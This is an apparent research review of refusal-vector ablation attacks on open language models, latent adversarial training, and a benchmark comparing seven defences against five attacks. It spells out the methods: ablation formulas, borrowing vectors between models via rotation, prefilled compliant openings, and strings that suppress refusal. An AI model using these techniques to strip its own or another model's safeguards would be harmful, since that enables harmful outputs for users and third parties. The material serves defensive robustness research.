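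Both the post and the abstract report that the latent-trained model did better against a shared vector and worse against its own, but only the post ranks the models overall. It bases the ranking on the columns in which all three models face the same vector, and treats the own-vector result as a warning that latent training yields a stronger attack vector. The abstract reports that latent-trained models are more robust to vectors from the other models, but qualifies this with their greater vulnerability to their own vectors.

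Both summaries somewhat overstate the results. The post's ranking holds in both same-vector columns, but the lead over the embedding-trained model could be due to chance. The researchers caution in both the post and the paper's discussion section that the evidence for better robustness is not conclusive.

The abstract's phrase "become more vulnerable" is harder to defend because it suggests that training weakened the model. Compared with the released model, the evidence for this is the 3.46-point deficit, which the paper describes as notably worse performance even though the intervals overlap. The gap with the embedding-trained model is real, but most of it reflects the poor vector that the attacker gets from that model. In the discussion section, the researchers also claim that the latent-trained model is more robust to vectors from both of the other versions, although they tested it only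 with the released model's vector.

They propose that latent training gave the model a more concentrated representation of refusal, which a single vector can capture better. This explanation is about the vector, and the figures support its premise well.

### Missing baselines and repeated runs

Abbas and colleagues do not report how often each version refused before the attack. This hardly matters for the released model, because Arditi and colleagues found that it complied with none of the HarmBench requests without any intervention. The other two versions were fine-tuned further, which may have changed how often they refused before the attack.

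Suppose, with invented numbers, that the released model refused 99% of the requests before ablation and the latent-trained model 95%. Each model's own vector would then have lowered its refusal rate by about 78 or 79 points, and the whole 3.46-point deficit would come from the lower starting rate. Training would still have made the model refuse less under attack, but through ordinary fine-tuning damage unrelated to ablation. The same reasoning applies to the latent-trained model's advantage under a shared vector. If training made it refuse more requests of all kinds, both harmful and harmless, some of that advantage might be a general tendency to refuse. A test on harmless requests would show this, but the paper doesn't include one.

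The paper also reports no repeated training runs. The confidence intervals show how much the refusal rates might vary with a different sample of requests, but not how much they might vary if the same model were trained again with another random seed, perturbation size or set of texts. Casper and colleagues' trojan results on Llama 2 depended on the dataset, so a second latent-trained model might well have yielded a weaker vector or been less resistant to attack. Because there was only one model of each kind, the z-values above apply only to these particular models and overstate how certain one can be about the training methods.

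Llama 2's results are also unusually sensitive to the system prompt. When Arditi and colleagues tested their altered version of the 7-billion-parameter model with 12 different system prompts, the attack succeeded 30.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. For Qwen 7B, the average was 76.7% and the standard deviation was 5.9 points. A difference of a few points on Llama 2 could therefore depend on the system prompt, especially if the extra training changed how strongly the model responds to it.

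Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model with one attack, and that other datasets might give other results. Most of the test requests came from the same collection as those used to compute the vectors, which probably favours the attacker. Young compared older and newer open models and found large differences in how much refusal survives ablation, so there is little reason to expect the exact percentages to carry over to another model. The finding most worth testing again is that latent training produced a stronger vector, since its advantage was similar on all three versions. But all three tests used the same vector from a single training run, so they don't show that latent training would produce such a vector every time.

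## Why latent training gave a stronger attack vector

The latent-trained Llama 2's refusal vector lowered refusal further than the released model's vector did on all three versions of the model. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to latent training having concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, which lets a single vector capture more of it. Another possibility is that training under perturbation leaves a model with more general features, which related models share, so a vector built from those features works on them too. Both explanations could be true, but concentration should matter mainly in the model under attack, while general features should also help the attacker on other models.

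### Singular values of the activation differences

To measure concentration, Abbas and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones and subtracted the harmless request's activations from the harmful one's. Each difference is one row of a matrix M. Singular value decomposition finds the direction v₁ along which the rows have the largest total squared length, then the direction v₂ with the largest total among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on. These totals are the squared singular values σ₁², σ₂² and so on. Dividing each by their sum, which equals the total squared length of the rows, gives that component's share.

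Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences (3, 2) and (3, −2). The total along the first axis is 9 + 9 = 18 and along the second 4 + 4 = 8, so the shares are 69% and 31%. The stable rank of M is

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

which is 26/18 ≈ 1.44 here. It is 1 when all the differences lie along one line, and it equals 1 divided by the first component's share.

The table applies this conversion to the shares that Abbas and colleagues found in the three versions of Llama 2 7B.

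| Version | First component | Second component | Both together | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 49.43% | 4.76% | 54.19% | 2.0 |
| Embedding-trained | 43.76% | 4.79% | 48.55% | 2.3 |
| Latent-trained | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% | 1.85 |

The stable ranks are correct only if Abbas and colleagues computed the shares from squared singular values and did not first subtract the mean difference from the rows. They do not say whether they subtracted it, or which layer they used. In the example, the mean difference is (3, 0), which is also the refusal vector. Subtracting it leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the second axis has a share of 100% and the refusal vector is gone from the matrix. Shares computed that way would describe how the pairs differ from one another, not how well one vector captures refusal. Abbas and colleagues may have subtracted the mean, because they call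 their shares "explained variance", a term often used for data with the mean removed.

### How much concentration can explain

If the shares do come from the uncentred matrix, they limit how much ablating a single vector can remove. Ablating any unit vector r removes at most σ₁² of the total squared length of the differences, because v₁ is the direction along which their squared length is largest. The limit is therefore 44% of the total in the embedding-trained model, 49% in the released one and 54% in the latent-trained one. When each model was attacked with its own vector, the embedding-trained model refused most often and the latent-trained model least often, as concentration predicts.

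But with only three models, the rankings by first share and by refusal would line up this way by chance one time in six. The sizes of the changes also differ. From the embedding-trained model to the released one, the first share rises by 5.7 points and refusal falls by 17.7. From the released model to the latent-trained one, the first share rises by about 5 points, but refusal falls by only 3.5, which could be due to chance.

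The latent-trained model's second component, which is about four times as large as in the other two models, is also a problem for this explanation. In the two-pair example, ablating the refusal vector (3, 0) leaves differences of (0, 2) and (0, −2), so a model that refuses whenever either component is large would still refuse both requests. If the latent-trained Llama 2 encoded refusal in two dimensions, as Abbas and colleagues suggest, a one-vector attack should leave more of the refusal encoding intact than in a model with a small second component.

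But the second component may have nothing to do with refusal. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic, length and wording, and a direction can account for much of that variation without affecting refusal. Even in the latent-trained model, ablating any single vector leaves at least 46% of the differences, yet the model failed to refuse 83% of the requests after such an ablation, so much of what remains must be irrelevant to refusal or insufficient to cause it. Abbas and colleagues did not report ablating the second component, alone or together with the first, which would show whether the model uses it to refuse.

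The results with borrowed vectors are the hardest to explain by concentration. The embedding-trained model's activations have the same stable rank whichever vector an attacker uses, but its refusal rate ranged from 38% under its own vector to 14% under the latent-trained model's. Likewise, the released model refused about half as often under the latent-trained model's vector as under its own. Its own difference of means was evidently not the best single vector for attacking it, so something other than its stable rank limited the attack.

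Concentration could still matter indirectly, by improving the vector. Suppose that all three versions use the same direction t for refusal, and that each model's difference of means gives a vector at some angle to t because it also picks up irrelevant differences. If the cosine of that angle is c, an activation along t keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its component along t after ablation. A vector with c = 0.8 leaves 36% and one with c = 0.95 leaves about 10%, on every model that uses t. If irrelevant differences are small in the latent-trained model, its vector would lie closer to t, and ablating it would weaken refusal more in all three versions. This fits the results, since switching to that vector lowered refusal by a similar amount, 9 to 10 points, on each version. But concentration would then explain only why the vector is accurate, and general features might explain that equally well.

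### Repeated refusal openings in OLMo 2

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* provides more direct evidence on concentration, from experiments on a small model, OLMo 2 1B, without adversarial training. Labunets found that refusal ends up in so few directions partly because many refusals in safety fine-tuning data open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

When a model learns to begin its answer with a token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

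g = Wp − w_r.

Here w_r is the vector that the output layer associates with r, p holds the model's predicted probabilities for all tokens, and Wp is the average of the tokens' vectors weighted by those probabilities. Training moves the activation against the gradient, towards w_r. If every refusal in the data starts with the same token, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests towards the same w_r, and the gradients lie close to one line unless Wp differs greatly between requests.

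A lemma in the paper makes the link to stable rank exact for the opening tokens themselves. For N refusals, write a matrix E with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of that refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The columns are perpendicular, because no refusal has two first tokens, and the squared length of each column is the number of refusals that start with its token. These counts are the squared singular values. They sum to N, so

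sr(E) = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (frequency of the commonest opening).

If 60 of 80 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 80/60 ≈ 1.33, no matter how varied the other 20 are. If eight openings each occur ten times, the stable rank is 8.

Varied openings do not necessarily produce varied activations deep inside the network, because the later layers, the output layer and the predictions lie in between. Labunets proved that multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix B changes its stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of B's largest to its smallest singular value. This limit becomes too loose to be useful over several layers. With κ = 2 at each of eight layers, it would allow a change by a factor of 4⁸ = 65,536, so the argument rests on measurements.

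In one test, Labunets left the model's weights unchanged and computed the gradients that training would produce on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals. The model had refused each request with an answer starting "I", and the paired refusals were drawn from a pool of between 1 and 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of openings. It was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer, so the effect persisted in the earlier layers.

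Labunets ran a second test on the unmodified model to study ablation. He chose nine sets of 80 harmful requests, all of which the model refused, and varied the number of different openings among the dataset's answers from 1 to 16 per set. For each set, he subtracted the mean harmless activation from the activation on each harmful request and computed the stable rank of the differences. For sets with more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation raised the share of harmful answers by less. The effect on the refusal rate was slight.

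The model received no training between the nine measurements, so this result is more about the choice of requests than the effects of training. Requests whose refusals open differently probably also differ more in subject, so any single vector would summarize them less well. The openings of the model's own refusals varied much less than those in the dataset, so the variety that mattered may not have been in the openings.

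Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence because it changes the openings but keeps the requests the same. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy learned 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, used nearly equally often. By the lemma, the stable ranks of these sets of openings are 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13. He stopped training each copy at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all the copies had similar refusal rates before ablation, and then ablated each copy's own refusal vector. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablation removed fewer refusals.

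However, the copies needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, and ablation had its largest effect in a narrow window during training. Part of the difference between copies could come from where in that window each one stopped. Labunets also computed the attack vector from the same questions he tested it on, and he did not test attacks that remove several directions at once. Spreading refusal out may help less against those attacks. He says varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

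Another of Labunets's results shows that stable rank alone doesn't determine how well ablation works. He tested OLMo 2 checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. Ablation lowered refusal much less after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, than after the later ones. Yet the checkpoints' refusal vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and their stable ranks largely overlapped. As he notes, stable rank measures how activations spread out, not how strongly any direction influences the answer.

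His stable ranks, between about 1 and 3, look similar to those of the Llama 2 models, but they come from differently constructed matrices. He subtracted the average harmless activation, whereas Abbas and colleagues subtracted the activation on an individual harmless request. Their method adds the variation among harmless requests to the matrix, which usually raises its stable rank.

Labunets did not study latent training, so his experiments don't show that perturbations concentrate refusal, but they do suggest another possible cause of the concentration in Llama 2. If Abbas and colleagues' unnamed fine-tuning texts contained many refusals with the same opening, the texts could have concentrated refusal on their own. The embedding-trained model's first component has a smaller share than the released model's, which is evidence against this explanation, but only if both trained versions were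 fine-tuned on the same texts.

### Several refusal directions in one model

Both measures of concentration start from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, but a model might also refuse using directions that contribute little to that difference. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They searched for a vector that makes the model answer harmful requests when ablated, makes it refuse harmless ones when added, and hardly changes its answers to harmless requests when ablated.

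They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_n, the cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_n b_n with all λᵢ ≥ 0,

except zero, and the aim was that every direction in the cone should control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension grew, and they did so faster in small Qwen models than in large ones.

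Five perpendicular directions are not necessarily five separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference of means, the activations' component along the difference of means also shrank in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps had linked the two directions. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

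Under this condition, the researchers still found several directions whose ablation made models comply far more often than ablating a random vector did. Each new direction was weaker than the ones before. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily increased compliance, and with four or more the attack was stronger than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers did not produce a similar increase. An attacker can also suppress these directions with text. Strings optimised to suppress one of them got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

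So a single vector can disable most refusals in a model that has several ways of refusing. The low stable ranks in Llama 2 and OLMo 2 are consistent with this, since they show only that one direction dominates the activation differences, not how many independent directions exist. Nobody has counted those directions before and after latent training. There may be fewer than the searches suggest, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same example answers, which they had produced with the difference of means. They acknowledge that this could limit how distinct the directions are.

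Their single optimised vectors also show that some vectors work better than a difference of means. Ablating either kind of vector made models comply about as often. When the researchers instead subtracted a fixed multiple of the vector, the optimised vectors did better on average and reduced the loss on a test of truthfulness by 40%. A vector borrowed from another model could therefore work better than the model's own.

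The choice of examples to average can make an even larger difference. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of non-compliance in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals of hateful or criminal requests, replies that the model lacks a capability, and requests for missing information. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two such vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Adding almost any of them still made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests, though in different styles.

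Removing them gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that a model stopped refusing after ablation, on a test set covering all the categories. The last column is for a vector the researchers computed from a mixture of the 11 kinds.

| Model | Weakest single-category vector | Median | Strongest | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
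| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Each row compares vectors on the same model, so the model's own concentration cannot explain the differences within a row. The vector from broader examples was much more damaging, partly because it matched the test set better than a vector from one category could. The figures for individual categories also need some caution. Joad and colleagues write that refusals of safety-related requests collapsed when they ablated the vector for core safety requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% they report for that vector here.

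To find out what the vectors have in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned set. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others belonged to one style or subject. A vector from a narrow set of examples will contain some of these specialised features, but using a mixture of examples averages many of them out. Latent training might have a similar effect by weakening the specialised features in the model itself. Even the fairly narrow set of requests that Abbas and colleagues used would then give a vector dominated by the shared features, which would be stronger because it was more general. No one has tested this explanation.

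### Attacks and directions that transfer between models

The idea that robust models yield more general attacks comes from work on image classifiers. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) uses the features of robust networks for targeted transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on one network to make another give a particular wrong answer. Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task shows why this could work. A classifier trained against small changes to every feature has to rely on the strong feature. A perturbation that flips the strong feature will also mislead any other classifier that uses it, whereas classifiers that rely on weak features may use different ones. For latent training, the evidence from images is weak, since Kumari and colleagues found only a slight gain in transfer.

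*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for how well refusal vectors transfer between models without adversarial training. It compared language models with 1 billion parameters from several pretraining runs on the same data. Every model received the same safety training, except that the order of the examples varied. One experiment used 12 models, four from each of three pretraining runs, and ablated each model's own refusal vector and then vectors from other models. The models initially failed to refuse between 22% and 30% of plain harmful requests, which rose to between 80% and 98% after ablation with their own vectors.

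Let V(v) be the share of plain harmful requests that a model fails to refuse after ablation with v, and V₀ the share without ablation. Chang and colleagues measured the strength of a borrowed vector b relative to the model's own vector o as

T = [V(b) − V₀] / [V(o) − V₀].

A value of 1 means that the borrowed vector raised compliance as much as the model's own, and 0 means that it did nothing.

| Source of the borrowed vector | Mean T | Range over 12 models |
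|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, other post-training order | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Other pretraining run | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Other pretraining run, after rotation | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Other pretraining run, rotation fitted to mismatched requests | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

Between models from the same pretraining run, the refusal vectors had an average cosine of 0.95 and worked about equally well when swapped between models. Between runs, the vectors were almost perpendicular, and a borrowed vector had no effect. Each run had apparently arranged its activations along different axes. The researchers recorded both models' activations on the same texts and found the rotation that best turned one set into the other. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot create a refusal direction that the source model lacks. After rotation, the borrowed vector had at least half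 the effect of the model's own in 11 of 12 cases.

They took the rotation method from Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), whose *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used it to transfer refusal directions to non-transformer networks. Removing the rotated direction made attacks succeed more often in every such network they tested, while removing a random direction rotated the same way had much less effect. They chose rotations because a more flexible map could construct the target's own refusal direction, so its success wouldn't show what the models share.

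The three versions of Llama 2 all come from one pretraining run, so their vectors should transfer well between them even without latent training. Only the extra strength of the latent-trained model's vector needs explaining. Chang and colleagues' results also limit how general we can take that vector to be. It may capture something that all descendants of the same base model share, but there is no reason to expect it to work on a model from another pretraining run unless it is rotated first.

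Text attacks show a similar but weaker pattern. Chang and colleagues measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts succeeded on 150 models from 25 different pretraining datasets, then correlated the success rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

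The study also shows that a vector from another model can easily work better than a model's own. One of the 12 models still refused 20% of plain harmful requests under its own vector, but only about 6% under the vector of another version from the same pretraining run. The two versions had the same safety training with the examples in a different order, and neither had any adversarial training. The model's own vector was weaker because it came from a poorly chosen layer and token position. With a vector from elsewhere in the same model, refusal fell to 5%.

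The choice of layer and token position mattered even more in all four models from a different pretraining run. They refused between 3% and 5% of the requests under vectors from the place selected for each model, but between 50% and 57% under vectors from one fixed place that suited the other runs. Abbas and colleagues took all three Llama 2 vectors from the last token at layer 14 and reported no comparison of token positions. Fine-tuning may have made that a better place to take a vector from in the latent-trained model and a worse one in the embedding-trained model, which could make the vectors differ in strength without any general change in how the models represent refusal.

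Another result suggests that a vector's strength doesn't depend only on its accuracy. Some rotated vectors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest refusal direction that Chang and colleagues had computed in the target model, yet worked as well as the model's own vector. Others had a cosine above 0.9 but reached only 59% to 79% of the own vector's effect. The first group may have done so well because compliance was already close to its ceiling, but that can't explain the second group's weaker effect. Lying closer to a known refusal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, so although the latent-trained Llama 2's vector does the most damage of the three, it isn't necessarily the most accurate.

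### An experiment to separate the explanations

Some useful checks need only the existing Llama 2 models. One is to measure the angles between the three refusal vectors, which Abbas and colleagues' paper does not give. If the latent-trained model's vector is nearly parallel to the released model's, the small component that differs must account for the extra damage, and ablating that component alone on the released model would show its effect. Another check is to recompute each vector from a broader mixture of requests. If the released model's vector then became as strong as the latent-trained model's, its earlier weakness would have come from the narrow examples.

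Neither check can establish whether concentration or perturbation made the vector stronger, because the latent-trained model had both. Labunets's method could vary them separately. One could fine-tune four models from the released Llama 2 on the same requests, with or without latent perturbations and with either uniform or varied refusal openings. If varied openings raise the stable rank in Llama 2 as they did in OLMo 2, this would give a latent-trained model with a high stable rank and an ordinarily trained one with a low stable rank. Each combination would need several training runs, since vectors can differ in strength for incidental reasons.

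The released model's refusal rate under each of the four vectors would help distinguish the two explanations. Concentration is the better explanation if the vector from the concentrated model trained without perturbations lowers that rate as much as the original latent-trained model's vector did, and the vector from the latent-trained model with a high stable rank does not. The opposite result would mean the perturbations make the vector stronger even when they don't concentrate refusal.

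## Seven defences under five attacks

No one has done that experiment yet, and the evidence on latent training so far comes from a single trained copy of Llama 2. Brugere and colleagues tested a simpler question much more broadly. They applied seven defences to each of eight open chat models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, repeating the training with three random seeds, and then attacked every defended model with directions computed from its own activations.

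The benchmark does not swap vectors between models, so it compares only R(D, d) with R(U, u) and cannot separate a model's resistance from its vector's strength.

### The defences and the attacks

The benchmark tests the targeted form of latent training developed by Sheshadri and colleagues, which perturbs embeddings as well as hidden layers. Four other defences specifically target ablation. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while a simulated attacker ablates its refusal vector, and ART does the same at the layer where ablation does the most damage. AMRA replaces the activations behind refusal with random stand-ins. INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own proposal, makes activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal vector. The last two have broader aims. Booster is meant to make a model harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and representation rerouting is meant to stop it from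 completing harmful answers.

The five attacks are:

- **Simple ablation** of the difference of means, as in the Llama 2 experiment.
- **An affine variant**, which sets the component along the refusal vector to its harmless average instead of zero. In its basic form, x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ), where μ is the mean activation on harmless requests.
- **Several directions**, which removes a whole set of vectors that point towards different groups of harmful requests.
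- **An automated search**, which tries many versions of ablation and keeps one that removes refusals while changing the model little otherwise.
- **A supplied opening**, or prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer.

In the two-dimensional example from the start, the harmless mean was (2, 1), with a component of 2 along r. Simple ablation moved the harmful request at (7, 1) to (4, −3). The affine variant moves it to (5.2, −1.4), which also has a component of 2 along r, so along r the request matches the average harmless one.

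The supplied opening is the only one of the five attacks that uses nothing from inside the model. This makes it a useful comparison, because a defence that does badly against it probably has a more general problem than a strong refusal vector.

### What a low harm score can hide

Brugere and colleagues graded answers with a scorer from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It combines three judgments:

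score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The ratings for how specific and how convincing the answer is go from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. An average harm score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the attack succeeded 60% of the time.

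The benchmark uses a small language model that Souly and colleagues trained to imitate these scores. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, it was off by 0.084 on average, compared with 0.580 for a search for refusal phrases. On answers that people rated at least somewhat harmful, its average error was 0.244, so individual scores are rough. Averages are more reliable, since the model scored only 0.023 too low overall. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders against two sets of human verdicts. The original StrongREJECT rubric came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement, but Mu did not test the small model.

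Gibberish scores 0, just like a refusal. This makes sense for judging an attack, since neither helps the attacker, but it means a defence can score very well by breaking the model. One ART-trained model responded to a harmless question about blog headlines by asking what the user meant, and an AMRA-trained model answered another harmless question with broken, repetitive text.

Brugere and colleagues therefore measured three other things. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses, many of which look superficially harmful. They combined these with the harm score and a general knowledge test:

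composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × (share of knowledge score kept)

The last factor cannot exceed 1. Because the formula takes the minimum, a low over-refusal rate cannot offset incoherent answers. Undefended Qwen 2.5 7B had an average harm of 0.504 over the five attacks. Its weakest quality measure was over-refusal, at 5.1%, so its composite is about 0.496 × 0.949 = 0.47.

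The extra measures change the rankings. On six of the eight models, at least one defence had lower harm than INSEP, but according to Brugere and colleagues, each of these defences lowered harm by degrading the model. AMRA reduced average harm on Gemma 2 2B to 0.007, but only 17% of that model's answers were direct. Latent training reduced it to 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but that model refused 86% of harmless test prompts. *AnchorRep* (2026) found the same problem with defences that change early layers. Some reached an attack success rate of 0% while producing garbled text, which a search for refusal phrases would not detect. *AnchorRep* recommends also reporting how often a defended model answers harmless prompts with gibberish.

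The benchmark has one set of quality scores for each defended model, not a separate set for each attack. A model that writes well normally but stops giving usable answers when attacked would still look well defended. This could matter especially for latent training, because Abbas and colleagues found that ablation at early layers made their latent-trained Llama 2 give many invalid answers.

### Results for Qwen 2.5 7B

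The table gives average harm on Qwen 2.5 7B, where lower is safer. The "lowest quality" column shows the smallest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal.

| Defence | Simple ablation | Affine variant | Several directions | Automated search | Supplied opening | Lowest quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.949 | 0.471 |
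| Latent training | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.833 | 0.517 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.961 | 0.291 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.942 | 0.607 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 0.416 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.936 | 0.864 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.949 | 0.551 |
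| Representation rerouting | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.950 | 0.459 |

Latent training clearly lowered harm under simple ablation, the affine variant and the supplied opening, but made no real difference under the attack using several directions. Under the automated search, the latent-trained model scored 0.015 higher than the undefended one. That gap is too small to be meaningful, because the undefended model's own score under the same search was 0.847 in this experiment and 0.678 when Brugere and colleagues evaluated it again for another.

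Latent training helped Qwen 2.5 7B against most of the fixed attacks, but it gave no protection against an attacker who could search for a good version of ablation. There is no sign that the training made the model more vulnerable.

### The other seven models

The next table gives all eight models' harm scores under simple ablation and the highest of each model's five harm scores. The highest score approximates what an attacker could achieve by trying every attack and keeping the best.

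| Model | Simple ablation: undefended | Latent training | ReFAT | Highest of five: undefended | Latent training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.452 | 0.003 | 0.637 | 0.832 | 0.004 | 0.637 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.320 | 0.206 | 0.688 | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.700 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.121 | 0.299 | 0.570 | 0.847 | 0.351 | 0.660 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.588 | 0.893 | 0.845 | 0.735 |
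| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.847 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.484 | 0.282 | 0.527 | 0.563 | 0.621 | 0.835 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.097 | 0.565 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.565 | 0.819 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.647 | 0.813 | 0.582 | 0.928 | 0.813 | 0.818 |

Under simple ablation, latent training lowered harm on five models and raised it on three. Two of the five hardly count as successes, because Mistral's score fell by only 0.007 and Llama 3.2 1B refused almost everything. Latent training lowered the average harm score across all eight models from 0.455 to 0.436, but with Llama 3.2 1B excluded, it raised the average from 0.456 to 0.498.

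Latent training did much better under the other attacks. It lowered harm on all eight models under the affine variant, the attack using several directions and the supplied opening. It lowered harm on six under the automated search, so the lack of protection on Qwen 2.5 7B was not typical. It also lowered the highest score on six of the eight models, though often not by much. An attacker could still reach a score of at least 0.56 on six of the latent-trained models.

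The increase on Phi-4 is by far the largest, with simple ablation going from 0.097 to 0.565 after latent training. The undefended model was not robust, since the automated search reached 0.840 on it. Simple ablation just happened to work badly. Latent training reduced the search's score to 0.165, so the attacker's best result got worse even though simple ablation became much more effective.

This resembles the Llama 2 experiment, where the latent-trained model resisted a given vector better, but the vector computed from it made a stronger attack. Latent training may have made the difference of means capture refusal more accurately in Phi-4. Checking this would require ablating the latent-trained Phi-4's vector in the undefended model.

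Like latent training, ReFAT and ART raised harm under simple ablation on Phi-4, to 0.819 and 0.518. All three perturb activations during training. The defences that do not train against such perturbations scored much lower, with Booster at 0.160, representation rerouting at 0.068 and INSEP at 0.006. The pattern is similar but weaker on Gemma 2 2B, the other model on which simple ablation had worked badly. ReFAT, latent training and ART scored 0.570, 0.299 and 0.180 there, compared with 0.121 for the undefended model, while the other defences scored between 0.007 and 0.123.

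This is the best sign in the benchmark that training on perturbed activations can help an attacker who computes a simple difference of means. But these two models' scores also had the most room to rise, and the defences differ in their training texts as well as their perturbations.

Some of the averages also combine very different training runs. Brugere and colleagues note that latent training with an unlucky seed often produced a model that refused nearly everything. On Gemma 2 2B, over-refusal after latent training averaged 41%, which would fit one of three models refusing almost everything and the other two refusing about 12%. If the model that refused almost everything scored close to zero for harm, the other two would average about 0.45 under simple ablation, compared with the reported average of 0.299.

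### ReFAT and the claim of harm

ReFAT supports the worry about adversarial training more than latent training does. Although ReFAT trains directly against ablation, it raised harm under simple ablation on five of the eight models. On Qwen 2.5 7B it lowered harm under simple ablation slightly, from 0.801 to 0.734, but raised it from 0.197 to 0.604 under several directions and from 0.101 to 0.528 under a supplied opening. ReFAT was the only defence with a higher average harm score than the undefended models, at 0.586 compared with 0.499 over all models and attacks. Its answers remained coherent and direct, so degraded text does not explain the result.

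ReFAT raised harm on seven of the eight models under the supplied-opening attack, which involves no vector. This suggests that the refusal vector is only part of the problem. The extra fine-tuning may simply have made the models more likely to comply. When Brugere and colleagues added examples of refusing after a compliant opening to ReFAT's training on Qwen 2.5 7B, harm under that attack fell from 0.532 to 0.199, still about twice the undefended model's score. As in the Llama 2 experiment, no control model was fine-tuned on the same texts without an adversary.

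ReFAT made weak attacks stronger, but it usually didn't help an attacker who picks the best of the five. With ReFAT, the highest score across the five attacks was lower than the undefended model's on six models, equal on one and higher only on OLMo 2 13B. The undefended models were already so vulnerable to the automated search that the highest score had little room to rise.

The poor results may also be due more to this version of ReFAT than to the method. Brugere and colleagues had no public code for it, so they wrote their own from the published description. They later tried 100 combinations of settings on Qwen 2.5 7B, which raised its composite only from 0.291 to 0.398. Even with the best combination, the defended model had more than twice the undefended model's harm under several directions.

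### Representation rerouting

Unlike adversarial training, representation rerouting does not search for perturbations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the attack. They reasoned that if training makes those states unusable, the developer does not need to anticipate the attack, and they compared this to a circuit breaker that cuts the current.

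The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let h₀(x) be the original's activations on a text x and h(x) those of the model in training. The loss has two parts:

- On harmful texts, max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))), which is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones or point further away.
- On ordinary texts, ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖, which keeps the activations where they were.

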